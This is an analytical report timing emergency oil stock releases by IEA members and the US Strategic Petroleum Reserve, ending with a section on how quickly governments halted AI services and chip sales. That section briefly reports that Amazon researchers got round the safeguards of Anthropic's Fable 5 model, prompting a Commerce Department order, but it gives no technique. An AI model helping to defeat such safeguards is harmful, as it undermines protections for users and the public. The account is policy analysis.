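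Europe's remaining 33 million barrels are harder to judge because most governments there published no schedule. Spain had planned from the start to release its oil in phases that depended on events. Germany and France were to supply most of what was left. Together they had pledged 34.1 million barrels in March, so either they had released little of their original pledge in eight months or they had since promised more. The Board's explanation in October makes the second plausible, but the Board did not name the countries that had raised their contributions.

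Governments had a reason to hold oil back. In May nobody knew how long the war would last, the IEA was warning that shrinking stocks could raise prices further, and releasing everything in the spring would have left less for the winter. But the agency also expected the market to remain severely short of oil until the end of September, with demand exceeding supply by as much as 6 million barrels a day in the second quarter. A plan designed around that shortage would probably have sped up releases from mid-May to early October, but they slowed.

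Most of the American shortfall was delay, and Europe's was probably a mixture of delay and deliberate pacing. A lack of oil didn't cause the shortfall, since members still held about 1.1 billion barrels of public emergency stocks in early October, including more than 200 million barrels of diesel. If each government had published a delivery schedule in March, we could tell delay from deliberate pacing.

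The October decisions left this weakness in place. The Board asked members to finish in a timely manner "consistent with national circumstances", almost the same wording as in March. Germany could therefore release its last barrel in April 2027, later than currently forecast, without missing any deadline set by the Board.

### Time from disruption to decision

All of these delays are counted from the IEA's decision. The time governments took to reach that decision has varied even more than the time they took to carry it out.

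| Decision | Start of the disruption | IEA decision | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 29 August, Katrina makes landfall | 2 September | 4 |
| 2011 | Mid-February, uprising in Libya | 23 June | About 128 |
| March 2022 | 24 February, Russia invades Ukraine | 1 March | 5 |
| April 2022 | 24 February, same invasion | 1 April | 36 |
| 2026 | 28 February, war in the Middle East begins | 11 March | 11 |

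The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. A war can begin days or weeks before much oil is lost, so the figures measure the response to the event, not to a known loss of supply.

The IEA's procedure accounts for very little of this time. In 2026, member governments met on 10 March and agreed to the release the next day, so ten of the eleven days had passed before they met. The agency's staff and the larger members had presumably been talking during those days, but no public record shows what they were waiting for.

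Governments were slowest when they thought other producers might fill the gap. They waited 168 days before the 1991 release for that reason, and it seems to have mattered again in 2011. The IEA's review of the Libyan action describes it as a bridge to extra supplies from the oil exporters' group OPEC and a response to the higher demand expected that summer. OPEC's output rose by 840,000 barrels a day in June 2011, the month of the decision. Waiting may have been sensible in both cases, since an early release could have used up stocks unnecessarily.

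In 1991 and 2011, deciding took longer than the action, which lasted 48 days in 1991 and 84 days in 2011. In 2026, deciding took only 11 days, but the last oil will leave storage about a year after the war began if members keep to the November schedule.

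## Tests, exercises and audits

The US Department of Energy has sold oil from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve three times just to test its procedures. The tests involve real bids, contracts and pipelines, so they show how long it takes to sell and move oil when no one has to decide whether a crisis justifies a release.

### Three American test sales

Before 1985 the government had tested its competitive sale only in simulations. Members of Congress wanted tests with real oil, and GAO's *Analysis of Oil Withdrawal and Distribution Tests for the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (1985) found that the reserve could handle all the scenarios they had suggested. In June 1985 Congress authorised test sales of up to 5 million barrels.

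For 1985, the table shows days since the sale opened, and for 1990 and 2014, it shows days since the energy secretary's order. The dates come from the Department of Energy, and a dash marks a missing date.

| Step | 1985 | 1990 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale opened or ordered | 18 November | 27 September | 12 March |
| Bids in | Day 8 | – | Day 2 |
| Winners announced | Day 9 | Day 13 | Day 5 |
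| First delivery | Day 23 | Day 22 | Day 19 |
| Last delivery | Day 51 | Day 67 | Day 65 |
| Sold (million barrels) | 1.0 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

In each test, the first oil moved after about three weeks, much as in the emergency sales of 1991 (20 days) and 2005 (24 days). The tests were therefore a good guide to how long an ordinary sale takes to start. But they don't show the shortest possible time, since the loans of 2026 began on day 9 and those after Hurricane Katrina took three days to start.

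Quicker paperwork made little difference. In 2014 the department chose the winning bidders four days sooner than in 1985, but they still waited 14 days for oil, so the first delivery also came only four days sooner. The terms of the 2014 sale set delivery for April. One barge took about 40,000 barrels on 31 March, and the rest left in April and May.

The amount of oil also had little effect on how long a sale took. The department took 51 days to sell and deliver 1 million barrels in 1985, 65 days for 5 million in 2014, and 71 days for the 30.6 million in the 2011 emergency sale. Most of that time must have gone on bidding, contracts and delivery schedules, because if it had gone on pumping, 30 times as much oil should have taken far longer.

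A test also gives officials advantages they lack in an emergency. Planning for the 2014 sale began on 6 January, 65 days before the order. The department timed the sale for when refineries were restocking after their annual maintenance. After a hurricane, by contrast, many refineries may be closed.

The 1990 test shows most clearly that tests don't measure how long a government takes to decide on a release. Energy Secretary James Watkins ordered the test 56 days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, partly so that companies would know the procedure if a real release followed. One of the six types of crude attracted too few bids, but otherwise the test worked, and the first oil moved on 19 October, 22 days after the order. The president did not order an emergency release until 16 January 1991, almost three months later. The government had good reasons to wait, but nobody could have predicted that wait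 from how quickly the test delivered oil.

### Full pipelines and busy docks in 2014

The department held the 2014 test because the flow of oil around the reserve had changed. Companies had built the Gulf coast's pipelines largely to carry imported and offshore crude to refineries there and inland. By 2014, as production grew in Texas, North Dakota and Canada, crude was flowing towards the coast instead. The Ho-Ho pipeline, for example, used to carry crude west from Houma in Louisiana to Houston, but its owner reversed it in 2013. The test used the two storage sites that these changes affected most, West Hackberry and Big Hill.

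The sale attracted bids for 18.5 million barrels, nearly four times the amount on offer. Moving the oil was harder, according to the Department of Energy's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve Test Sale 2014* (2014). Some buyers could not get space on the Ho-Ho pipeline, so they stored their crude at a terminal in Nederland, Texas, until space became available. Other customers had already reserved all of that terminal's storage, so in a larger release a buyer without a tank there might have had nowhere to store its oil. The department extended the delivery period into May because of pipeline scheduling problems.

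Ships offered little relief. New pipelines were bringing more crude to the terminals around Port Arthur, which made their docks busier, and the Nederland terminal planned to convert one of its five tanker docks to handle liquefied petroleum gas. The department had reduced the minimum cargo for tankers to attract smaller American ships, but no tanker took any oil. One buyer had planned to use a tanker but could not find an American one, so it switched to a pipeline. Barges made nine deliveries but carried under 8 per cent of the oil, and the department concluded that they were too small to be the main means of delivery in a big release.

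All the oil leaving Big Hill passed through one set of meters, which could serve only one destination at a time. When two buyers wanted oil at once, one had to reschedule. The meters also broke down for 72 hours, though the site had no deliveries due then. Small faults like these are hard to find without moving real oil, which is probably the best argument for test sales.

The department also concluded that it had rushed the bidding. Companies had two business days to bid, but they generally need at least five to work out an offer and arrange bank guarantees. In March 2026 the department again allowed two business days, and companies took just over half of the 86 million barrels on offer. In the last round that year they had five business days and took nearly all of the 40 million barrels on offer. This is weak evidence that cutting three days from the bidding reduces the amount companies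 take, because the amounts on offer and market conditions also differed.

### How fast the reserve can pump

The department's criteria require the reserve to start oil flowing within 13 days of a presidential decision and to reach its maximum rate, if necessary, within 15 days. The maximum is 4.4 million barrels a day for up to 90 days, according to GAO's *Energy Security* (2026).

None of the test sales delivered oil within 13 days, but that doesn't show the reserve was unready. Site staff can prepare the pumps while the department collects bids, so 13 days of preparation doesn't delay a sale that takes three weeks to start. It could delay a faster release, although in 2026 the reserve needed only nine days.

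In use, the reserve has stayed far below its maximum rate.

| Rate | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Design maximum | 4.4 |
| Department's estimate of pumping capacity, December 2025 | 2.7 |
| Planned for the 2026 loans | 1.43 |
| 2022 release | About 1 |
| Busiest week scheduled in 2011 | 0.86 |
| Average for the 2026 loans, to 27 November | 0.58 |
| Busiest week of the 2014 test | 0.19 |

Buyers' demand determined most of these rates. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2014), the department's internal auditor, found that the reserve had supplied oil as fast as buyers wanted it in every emergency until then. It also noted that the reserve did not fully meet all of its performance criteria.

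The 2025 estimates also help explain why the 2026 loans moved so slowly. Each site can deliver oil only as fast as its pumps and the surrounding commercial pipelines and docks allow. Bryan Mound in Texas, for example, could pump 1.5 million barrels a day, but local pipelines and terminals could take only about 1 million. Using the lower of the two figures for each site gives a total of about 2.2 million barrels a day. At that rate, the American pledge of 172 million barrels would have taken about 78 days to leave storage.

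Hot weather reduces this total, because warm crude gives off dangerous gases. A committee that advises the department found that most of the oil at Bayou Choctaw could not be delivered in the warm months until the site had chillers. The other sites could still have delivered about 1.75 million barrels a day, more than the planned 1.43 million. The loans therefore probably fell behind mainly because of the shortage of borrowers and the collection dates they chose, rather than because of pumps and pipelines.

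However, these are estimates of what the equipment could do, and the reserve has never sustained much more than a million barrels a day. Even that rate required staff in 2022 to work extra hours, make repeated emergency repairs to leaking pumps and pipes, postpone construction and negotiate with commercial terminals to make room for the oil. The department still met the president's target, and GAO calls the 2022 release the most intense test the reserve has had.

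The US Department of Energy never formally evaluated its 2022 release of 180 million barrels, and officials told GAO that other work had taken priority. The law requires a report to Congress on every test sale, so there is a detailed account of the 5 million barrels sold in 2014. A similar report on the 2022 release might have shown how much of the time was spent selling the oil and how much was spent moving it.

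### An ageing reserve

The reserve is in worse condition than its record suggests. In December 2025 the department put its pumping capacity at 61 per cent of the design rate. The Big Hill site, which held 90 million barrels, could not deliver any oil because of construction work. Two other sites were slower because their caverns held too little oil. More than a quarter of the reserve's crude was unavailable.

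The work at Big Hill is part of a $1.4 billion programme to keep the reserve going for another 25 years. In 2016 the department expected to finish the programme between 2022 and 2024. It now expects to finish in early 2028, with much less work done than planned and none at West Hackberry. Most caverns there have only one well, so if the well fails, the oil is out of reach until someone drills another. The department has recorded 16 major equipment failures across the reserve since 2013, and officials told GAO that "Band-Aids" were holding the infrastructure together.

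The 2026 release has probably slowed the reserve's deliveries further, because low oil levels in the caverns were already limiting two of its sites. In October the reserve was on course to fall to about 243 million barrels, according to Occhino's 2026 Fortune article, *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster*. The energy secretary has warned that taking out too much oil could damage the caverns.

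At that level the president could no longer use the weaker of the two powers to release oil, because the law forbids using it to take the reserve below 252 million barrels. The president could still use the stronger power, which presidents used within a day in 1991 and 2005, so the legal delay need not grow. Physical delay has been a small part of the total so far, but it could matter more in the next release.

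### The IEA's exercises

The American tests involved one country. The IEA runs exercises for all its members, but these don't move any oil. The first seven, held from 1976 to 1992, tested the treaty's system for sharing oil among members, and each took many weeks. When the agency switched to releasing stocks onto the market, it had to redesign the exercises completely.

The modern version has two parts, according to the OECD's *Compendium of International Organisations' Practices*, published by the organisation of mostly wealthy countries to which the IEA belongs:

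- An exercise by email tests whether officials in each capital can communicate with the agency and send it emergency data.
- A two-day exercise in Paris takes delegates through invented supply crises and the steps of the Initial Contingency Response Plan. A retired oil executive usually leads the discussion, and the agency's staff act in films about the crisis.

Members don't have to attend the exercises, though all of them generally do. The agency takes about six months to prepare each one. A committee of member governments reviews the results in confidence, so outsiders can't tell how quickly each country responded.

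The exercises are meant to take place every two years, partly because the officials who know the system change jobs. The IEA held the ninth in June 2018 (IEA, 2018) and postponed the next because of the pandemic. According to the IEA, the tenth brought more than 100 delegates to Paris on 19 November, apparently in 2024. If that date is right, members carried out both releases of 2022 almost four years after their last joint exercise. The United States still offered oil within a day and Spain's cabinet acted within three days, though Spain took 46 days over the second release.

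An exercise can show that officials know whom to call and what to send, but not whether a minister would hesitate to sign a real order, because a decision in an exercise has no real consequences. Exercises also don't test what happens when many countries sell oil at once and their buyers compete for the same tankers and docks. In 2014, buyers of only 5 million barrels from two American sites had trouble finding pipeline space, so competition for transport could cause substantial delays in a large joint release.

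### Peer reviews of national systems

The IEA also reviews each member's emergency system about every five years. Officials from other member countries join the agency's staff to check procedures and institutions, and the agency publishes the main recommendations, according to an IEA pamphlet.

The agency's estimate that most governments need two to seven days to begin offering oil probably comes from these reviews, since its 2007 and 2014 books on emergency response draw heavily on them. The estimate is best read as the time a government needs once it wants to act, because Spain and Japan both took longer over the second release of 2022.

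The IEA (2007) lists six countries that had made or planned notable changes to their stockholding systems. Belgium set up a stockholding agency and Turkey planned one. New Zealand bought rights to oil held abroad, Norway introduced a stockholding requirement for companies, and Poland and Britain changed how they calculated their company requirements. These changes all concern who holds the oil and how much, and none shortens the legal steps for releasing it. But the list covers stockholding, so it could easily omit reforms to release procedures.

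In its 2007 book, the agency suggests keeping public emergency oil in separate tanks inside commercial tank farms, where inspectors can measure it and companies can bring it into use quickly. Oil in its own remote storage may take longer to reach the market.

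## Stock levels and prices as a check on official dates

Governments date their own releases, so comparing those dates with oil stocks and prices is a useful check. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes the level of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve every week. These figures are only a partly independent check, because the EIA is part of the Department of Energy, which runs the reserve.

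### Weekly levels of the American reserve

The department said its first delivery in 2026 was on Friday 20 March. *DOE has released 17.5 million barrels from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve since March*, an EIA analysis (Peterson, 2026), puts the reserve at 397.9 million barrels on 24 April, which implies 415.4 million on 20 March. The levels for the weeks in between come from EIA's *Crude Oil Stocks for Week Ending April 03 2026 DATA OVERVIEW* (2026) and Trading Economics' *United States Strategic Petroleum Reserve Crude Oil Stocks*.

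| Date in 2026 | Level (million barrels) | Average fall since previous date (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | 415.4 | – |
| 27 March | 415.1 | 0.05 |
| 3 April | 413.3 | 0.26 |
| 10 April | 409.2 | 0.59 |
| 17 April | 405.0 | 0.59 |
| 24 April | 397.9 | 1.01 |
| 3 July | 319.5 | 1.12 |
| 7 August | 298.7 | 0.59 |
| 28 August | 286.6 | 0.58 |
| 27 November | 270.5 | 0.18 |

The stock data support the official start date to within a week. RBN Energy's *Strategic crude oil reserve extends drawdown 14 straight weeks* counts the week to 19 June as the 13th weekly fall in a row, so the first was in the week to 27 March. The department's later totals also fit the stock data. It reported more than 10 million barrels delivered by 17 April, and the reserve had fallen by 10.4 million barrels by then.

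These figures show the net change, so they can understate deliveries from the reserve. EIA's *Weekly Stocks* puts the reserve at 402.7 million barrels on 11 July 2025, and it grew by an average of about 350,000 barrels a week between then and the war. If oil was still arriving at that rate in late March, deliveries in the first week were nearly twice the recorded fall of 378,000 barrels.

The slow start mostly reflected the delivery dates in the contracts. Argus Media's *US starts emergency crude release from SPR* (2026) reports that the department scheduled the first 45.2 million barrels for delivery from 1 April to 31 May, with earlier delivery possible. At an even pace, 17.8 million barrels would have left by 24 April, almost exactly the amount that did. Some of the oil that left may have come from later loans, but there is little sign that the reserve failed to deliver what buyers had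 booked.

The reserve could also deliver oil at close to the planned rate of 1.43 million barrels a day. Gulf News' *Emergency US oil reserves hit near two-year low amid global supply shock* (2026) reports that the reserve fell by 9.9 million barrels in the week to 15 May, or 1.41 million a day. The level reported in S&P Global's *US strategic oil reserve falls to lowest level since 1983* (2026) implies an average fall of 1.12 million a day over the ten weeks to 3 July.

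At that average rate, all 172 million barrels of the American pledge would have left the reserve by about 21 August. The last loans are due for delivery in December, so commercial delay probably accounts for roughly four months of the release. This assumes the reserve could have kept up that rate as its caverns emptied, which may be optimistic.

Withdrawals then slowed as the contracts ran out. According to EIA's *Crude Oil Stocks for Week Ending AUGUST 28 2026 DATA OVERVIEW* (2026), the reserve had fallen by about 129 million barrels by 28 August, close to the 133 million then under contract. From late August to late November, the reserve fell on average at about a sixth of the rate in May and June.

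### What stock data show about earlier releases

For older releases, how useful stock data are depends on how often they were published and what else was changing stocks at the time. EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil Ending Stocks SPR* (2008) shows that the reserve held 17.2 million barrels less at the end of 1991 than a year earlier. The emergency sale that year was 17.3 million barrels, so the annual figures confirm its size. But the annual figures don't reveal the Katrina release in 2005, because the government was filling the reserve for most of that year and it grew by 8.9 million barrels overall.

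Peterson notes that the 7.1 million barrels released in the week to 24 April 2026 was the largest weekly release since early October 2022. At least that much must therefore have left in the week to 7 October 2022, more than six months after IEA members agreed to that year's second release. This fits the plan to deliver oil through October. The Washington Examiner's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve hits lowest level since January 1983* is therefore wrong to date President Biden's approval of the release to July 2023.

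The best evidence that oil moved in 2011 comes from trade. *Lessons Learned From the 2011 Strategic Petroleum Reserve Release* (Clayton 2012), a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found that the United States imported less light crude while refiners were receiving reserve oil. West African cargoes that would normally have gone to America became available to European refiners. American commercial stocks kept to their usual seasonal pattern, which suggests that refiners used the government oil in place of imports. But imports from West Africa were already in long-term decline, so the release can't account for the whole drop.

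The 2011 release also started an argument about physical delay. Edward Morse, an oil analyst at Citigroup, thought the reserve could deliver little more than that summer's flow of about 500,000 barrels a day, because companies had reversed pipelines and ports were congested. The department said it could deliver 4.25 million. In the week in May 2026, the reserve delivered nearly three times Morse's figure but only a third of the department's, so his estimate was too low, at least for the reserve as it is now connected.

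### When a fall in company stocks proves little

Stock data are much less useful for lowered obligations. Suppose a government lets companies hold 3 million barrels less, and their stocks fall by 3 million the next month. The order may have caused the fall, or the companies may have been about to sell that oil anyway. If stocks don't fall, the companies may have ignored the order, or the order may have led them to cancel a planned increase. To measure the order's effect, an analyst has to estimate what stocks would have been without it.

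In Japan, company stocks fell by about 7 million barrels in March 2022, but they had been falling almost as fast before the government lowered the amount companies had to hold. If stocks would have kept falling at the earlier rate without the change, it accounts for only about half a million barrels of the drop. It accounts for more if the decline would otherwise have slowed as winter ended.

Clayton doubts that the European orders of 2011 achieved much. They covered 13.8 million barrels, nearly all refined products such as diesel. Companies there already held far more than the legal minimum, so they could have sold more before the orders if it had been profitable, but refiners were earning very little or losing money on the fuel they made. Goldman Sachs analysts expected the lower minimum to have an "almost negligible" effect on prices.

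The IEA replied that lowering companies' stockholding obligations was "no less effective" than public sales, since companies could use the extra freedom over the following months. Clayton seems right to accept this in theory but not for the European market that summer.

Comparing companies' stocks can help show whether the order had an effect. Only companies close to the old minimum need permission to sell, so their stocks should fall more than those of companies with a large surplus. If both groups' stocks fell equally, the order probably did little. Governments need each company's stock figures to enforce the obligation, so they should already have most of the data.

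Public releases raise a similar problem, because a refiner can buy government oil and store it. On 28 August 2026, American commercial crude stocks were 3.8 million barrels higher than a year earlier, while the government reserve was 118 million barrels lower, so companies had evidently not stored most of the government's oil. But the totals don't show what would have happened without the loans. Companies' own stocks might have fallen sharply, or companies might have imported more and exported less.

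### Prices fell before the oil moved

Clayton writes that the 2011 action lasted from 23 July to 15 September, or 54 days. "July" is probably a slip for "June", because the IEA announced the action on 23 June, and Clayton gives that date for the announcement too. Counting from 23 June gives 84 days. The correction matters for the price evidence because the largest price movements came before 23 July.

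Brent crude, the main international benchmark, fell 6 per cent on 23 June and another 2 per cent the next day. By the first week of July it had recovered and was $4 a barrel higher than on the day of the announcement. This all happened before the department awarded its contracts on 11 July, let alone delivered any oil.

Similarly, American crude fell by $1.90 to $67.57 a barrel on 2 September 2005, the day of the IEA's announcement, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Oil prices fall as stockpiles are released* (2005). By the following Monday, Brent was close to its price before Hurricane Katrina. The first oil from the American sale did not move until 26 September. The loans had begun by then, but refineries were also restarting and traders had arranged about 30 cargoes of petrol for the United States, so the release was not the only reason for the fall.

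Prices can react this early because companies can store oil. A trader may be holding crude to sell in August. If the trader believes an announcement that governments will supply 60 million barrels over the summer, that alone lowers the price they expect in August and makes waiting less attractive. If they sell now instead, today's price falls, and private oil reaches refiners before any government oil does.

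For the same reason, we can't use the fall in price to work out how long the later steps took. If everyone expects reserve oil in August and it arrives on time, its arrival isn't news and the price need not change. A release with a slow tender and one with slow pumps could cause the same fall on the first day. Prices don't measure legal delay either, since a president may sign the order before the announcement or the day after without traders noticing the difference.

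Prices can also rise again while a release is going to plan. In 2011 the outlook for the world economy improved, and the Dow Jones share index rose by more than 6 per cent between 24 June and 7 July. Clayton adds that the release itself can push prices up, because governments will probably have to buy oil later to refill their reserves and traders may conclude that oil producers have little spare capacity. Futures prices fit this explanation, since by 30 June oil for delivery after January 2012 cost more than it had before the announcement.

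Doubts about what governments will do next can have the same effect. Prices jumped in July 2011 on the day news spread that Germany and Italy were reluctant to approve a second release. Some commentators blamed the jump on the news, although it didn't affect the oil already on its way.

Price differences are a better guide to delivery than the price itself. In spring 2011, buyers were paying more for Brent available immediately than for Brent delivered months later, a sign that oil was scarce. This premium almost disappeared when the IEA announced the release, then returned strongly in the autumn once all the emergency oil had been delivered, which is some evidence that the deliveries had been easing the shortage. But the premium fell before the deliveries, so even this measure mixes the effect of the announcement with the effect of the deliveries.

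### Estimates of the effect on prices

Whether the 2011 release worked depends on what prices would have been without it. Saudi Arabia's oil minister, Ali al-Naimi, said in 2012 that the release had done nothing. The IEA's deputy head told the US Senate that it had played "at least a partial role" in avoiding a damaging rise. Later prices can't show who was right, because Libyan production recovered, Saudi Arabia produced more and the world economy weakened in the same months.

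In *Does Drawing Down the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve Help Stabilize Oil Prices?* (2019), Kilian and Zhou, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, tried to separate these causes. They built a statistical model from monthly data for 1977 to 2018 on world oil production, economic activity, the oil price, total crude stocks and the level of the American reserve. They identified changes in the reserve that conditions in the oil market did not explain, then estimated how those changes affected the inflation-adjusted oil price.

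| Episode | Period in the model | Estimated effect on the oil price |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War sales | October 1990 to April 1991 | Down 6%, or just under $2 a barrel |
| Heating oil exchange | September 2000 to June 2004 | Down as much as 14%, or $4, but up $2 by the end |
| Hurricane Katrina | September to November 2005 | Down 6%, or $3 |
| Libyan war | June to October 2011 | Down 11%, or $12 |

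The estimate for 2011 is surprisingly large. The United States sold 30.6 million barrels, about a third of one day's world consumption at the time. Other IEA members made nearly as much oil available in the same months, and the model doesn't measure their releases separately, so the estimate for the American oil may include some of their effect. But Kilian and Zhou warn that their method may miss part of the effect when the announcement and the delivery fall in different months, as they did in 2011. The model may then attribute the early price fall to a change in companies' demand for stored oil.

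For this reason the estimates don't separate the effects of announcement and delivery either. Kilian and Zhou contrast their approach with earlier work by Stevens and by Newell and Prest, some of which used movements in futures prices around announcements. That method isolates the effect of the announcement better, because little else changes in such a short period, but it can't measure the effect of the oil arriving weeks later.

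There is less evidence for the two most recent releases, because Kilian and Zhou's data end in 2018. Visualizing Energy's *Can releases from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve lower energy prices?* reports two forecasts for the American release of 2022. The Treasury expected it to reduce petrol prices by 38 cents a gallon, and many other analysts expected about 15 cents. Because these are forecasts and differ so widely, neither helps much in judging the release.

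The American loans of 2026 may have a weaker lasting effect on prices than a sale of the same size, because traders know that borrowers will need oil to repay them. Kilian and Zhou found that exchanges tend to raise the price in the long run, as the heating oil exchange did. But that exchange lasted nearly four years in a much calmer market, so it is a rough guide at best to loans made during a war.

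## How fast governments have stopped AI services and chip sales

Governments have occasionally ordered AI companies to withdraw a service or stop selling chips. The same dates used to time an oil release can be used for these orders, with compliance (the moment the company stops) in place of first delivery. In the best-documented case, the US Commerce Department made the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026. Users lost access less than five hours after the order arrived.

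### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the Fable release several times in advance and officials had not objected.

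| Date in 2026 | US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Night | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got round the safeguards |
| 12 June | Morning | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, and it refuses |
| 12 June | 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June | 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order |
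| 12 June | About 10 pm | Users lose access |
| 26 June | – | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | – | The department withdraws the order |
| 1 July | – | Anthropic restores access |

The government therefore issued a binding order about a day after Amazon's warning, and Anthropic took about four hours and 40 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the order arrived, and Axios reported the other times on 12 June.

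The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* instead counts the 90 minutes from the written order, which would mean Anthropic missed the deadline by about three hours, with no reported penalty. The Axios version is more likely to be right, because it attributes the 1 pm call to a source at the company and The Decoder relies partly on Axios. If so, the informal deadline passed at 2:30 pm without effect, and Anthropic stopped only when it had a legal order.

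The order restricted access only for foreign nationals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any of them access to the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Americans could lawfully have kept using the models, but Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A company that already checked passports might have kept its American customers, so the same order could cut off far fewer users another time.

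### The legal power

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such a letter binds the company immediately, whereas a rule normally requires public notice and time for comments. The department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

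The law already gave the government this power, so Congress did not have to act. Official policy gave companies little warning. The Center for American Progress points out that an executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new AI models. The letter followed ten days later.

The legal basis was open to challenge. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the letter restricted foreign nationals from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that neither provision establishes that using a model counts as exporting it. Users receive answers to their questions, but never the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department had treated cloud computing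 as a service outside the export rules, and had written in 2016 that having potential access to a technology does not amount to receiving it.

Two main arguments support the government. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology, for example if they help someone build a cyberweapon. Foreign developers can also train their own models on the answers and so copy some of the original's abilities. These arguments could justify controls on particular answers or customers, but they are a weak basis for cutting off every foreign user. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already clearly covered it.

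These doubts did not slow compliance. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, 11 days after the models went offline, and the department withdrew the order a week later. A short order can end before a court rules on it, but judges would have time to rule on an order meant to last for years, so its legal basis would matter more.

### What continued inside Anthropic

The order restricted access to two named models. Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, its most capable remaining public model. The order did not require Anthropic to stop training, and the company trained a new safety classifier with the government's cooperation while the order was in force. The classifier is a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests.

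The order applied to some of Anthropic's own researchers, because it covered employees who were neither American citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein warned that this could keep out some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic did not say in its announcements whether its American staff kept using the models internally. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a forum post that its author calls low-confidence, states that Anthropic had to suspend its own access too, and that staff could use Opus 4.8 instead.

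If that is right, the order may have slowed the development of later models indirectly. The post cites informal estimates by Anthropic employees that Mythos made their research about four times as fast, and an outside estimate of 1.55 times. Even at the lower figure, losing the model would slow research significantly. But the order lasted under three weeks and Opus 4.8 could do some of the same work, so the total delay was probably a matter of days.

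Some customers may also have kept access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that selected American organisations still had it, but also says that the partner organisations had lost their access, so the article is poor evidence either way.

### How the order ended

Officials first said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The letter set no end date. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the government and Anthropic then held daily talks. Lutnick approved the first organisations on day 14 and withdrew the whole order on day 18.

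By then Anthropic's new classifier was blocking the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic had also found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the report's one working demonstration of an attack. It is hard to tell whether the technical fix or the negotiations mattered more. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned both safeguards and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on future releases.

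The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the department set no criteria for doing so. On 13 October, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the government had still not published its framework for advanced models, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Companies therefore can't tell in advance what would lead to another order.

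The government got a similar result from OpenAI without an order. The White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and the company agreed to release it in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). On 26 June, only a short list of government-approved partners received the model. Anthropic had refused a similar request two weeks earlier, and the order against it may have persuaded OpenAI to cooperate. Delaying a launch is also easier than withdrawing a model that customers already use.

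### Italy's orders on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, almost as quickly in 2023. On 30 March its president signed an urgent order barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority announced the order the next day, and OpenAI blocked Italian users that evening, several hours after the announcement and about a day after the signature.

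The authority objected mainly that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models and did not check users' ages. On 11 April it listed the changes it wanted, most of them by the end of the month. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, day 29, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. OpenAI did not have to retrain or delete any model.

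The authority had much less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular in January 2025. On 28 January, it asked DeepSeek how the company used Italians' data and gave it 20 days to answer. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the authority ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy.

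DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January, the day before the order, but its website apparently kept working for Italian users afterwards. DeepSeek therefore has no clear compliance date and may never have fully complied. OpenAI wanted to do business in Europe and faced fines of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whereas DeepSeek had no office in Italy and little to lose there.

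### Letters that stopped chip sales

Commerce had developed its fast procedure while restricting chip exports. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, that it needed a licence to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia. The requirement took effect immediately, according to Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator five days later. The company warned that it could lose about $400 million of sales to China in one quarter.

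The government also moved quickly to protect Nvidia's research. On 31 August it authorised the exports the company needed to continue developing the H100, since some of that work was in China. As with Anthropic, officials wanted to keep a product from certain users without stopping the company's work on it.

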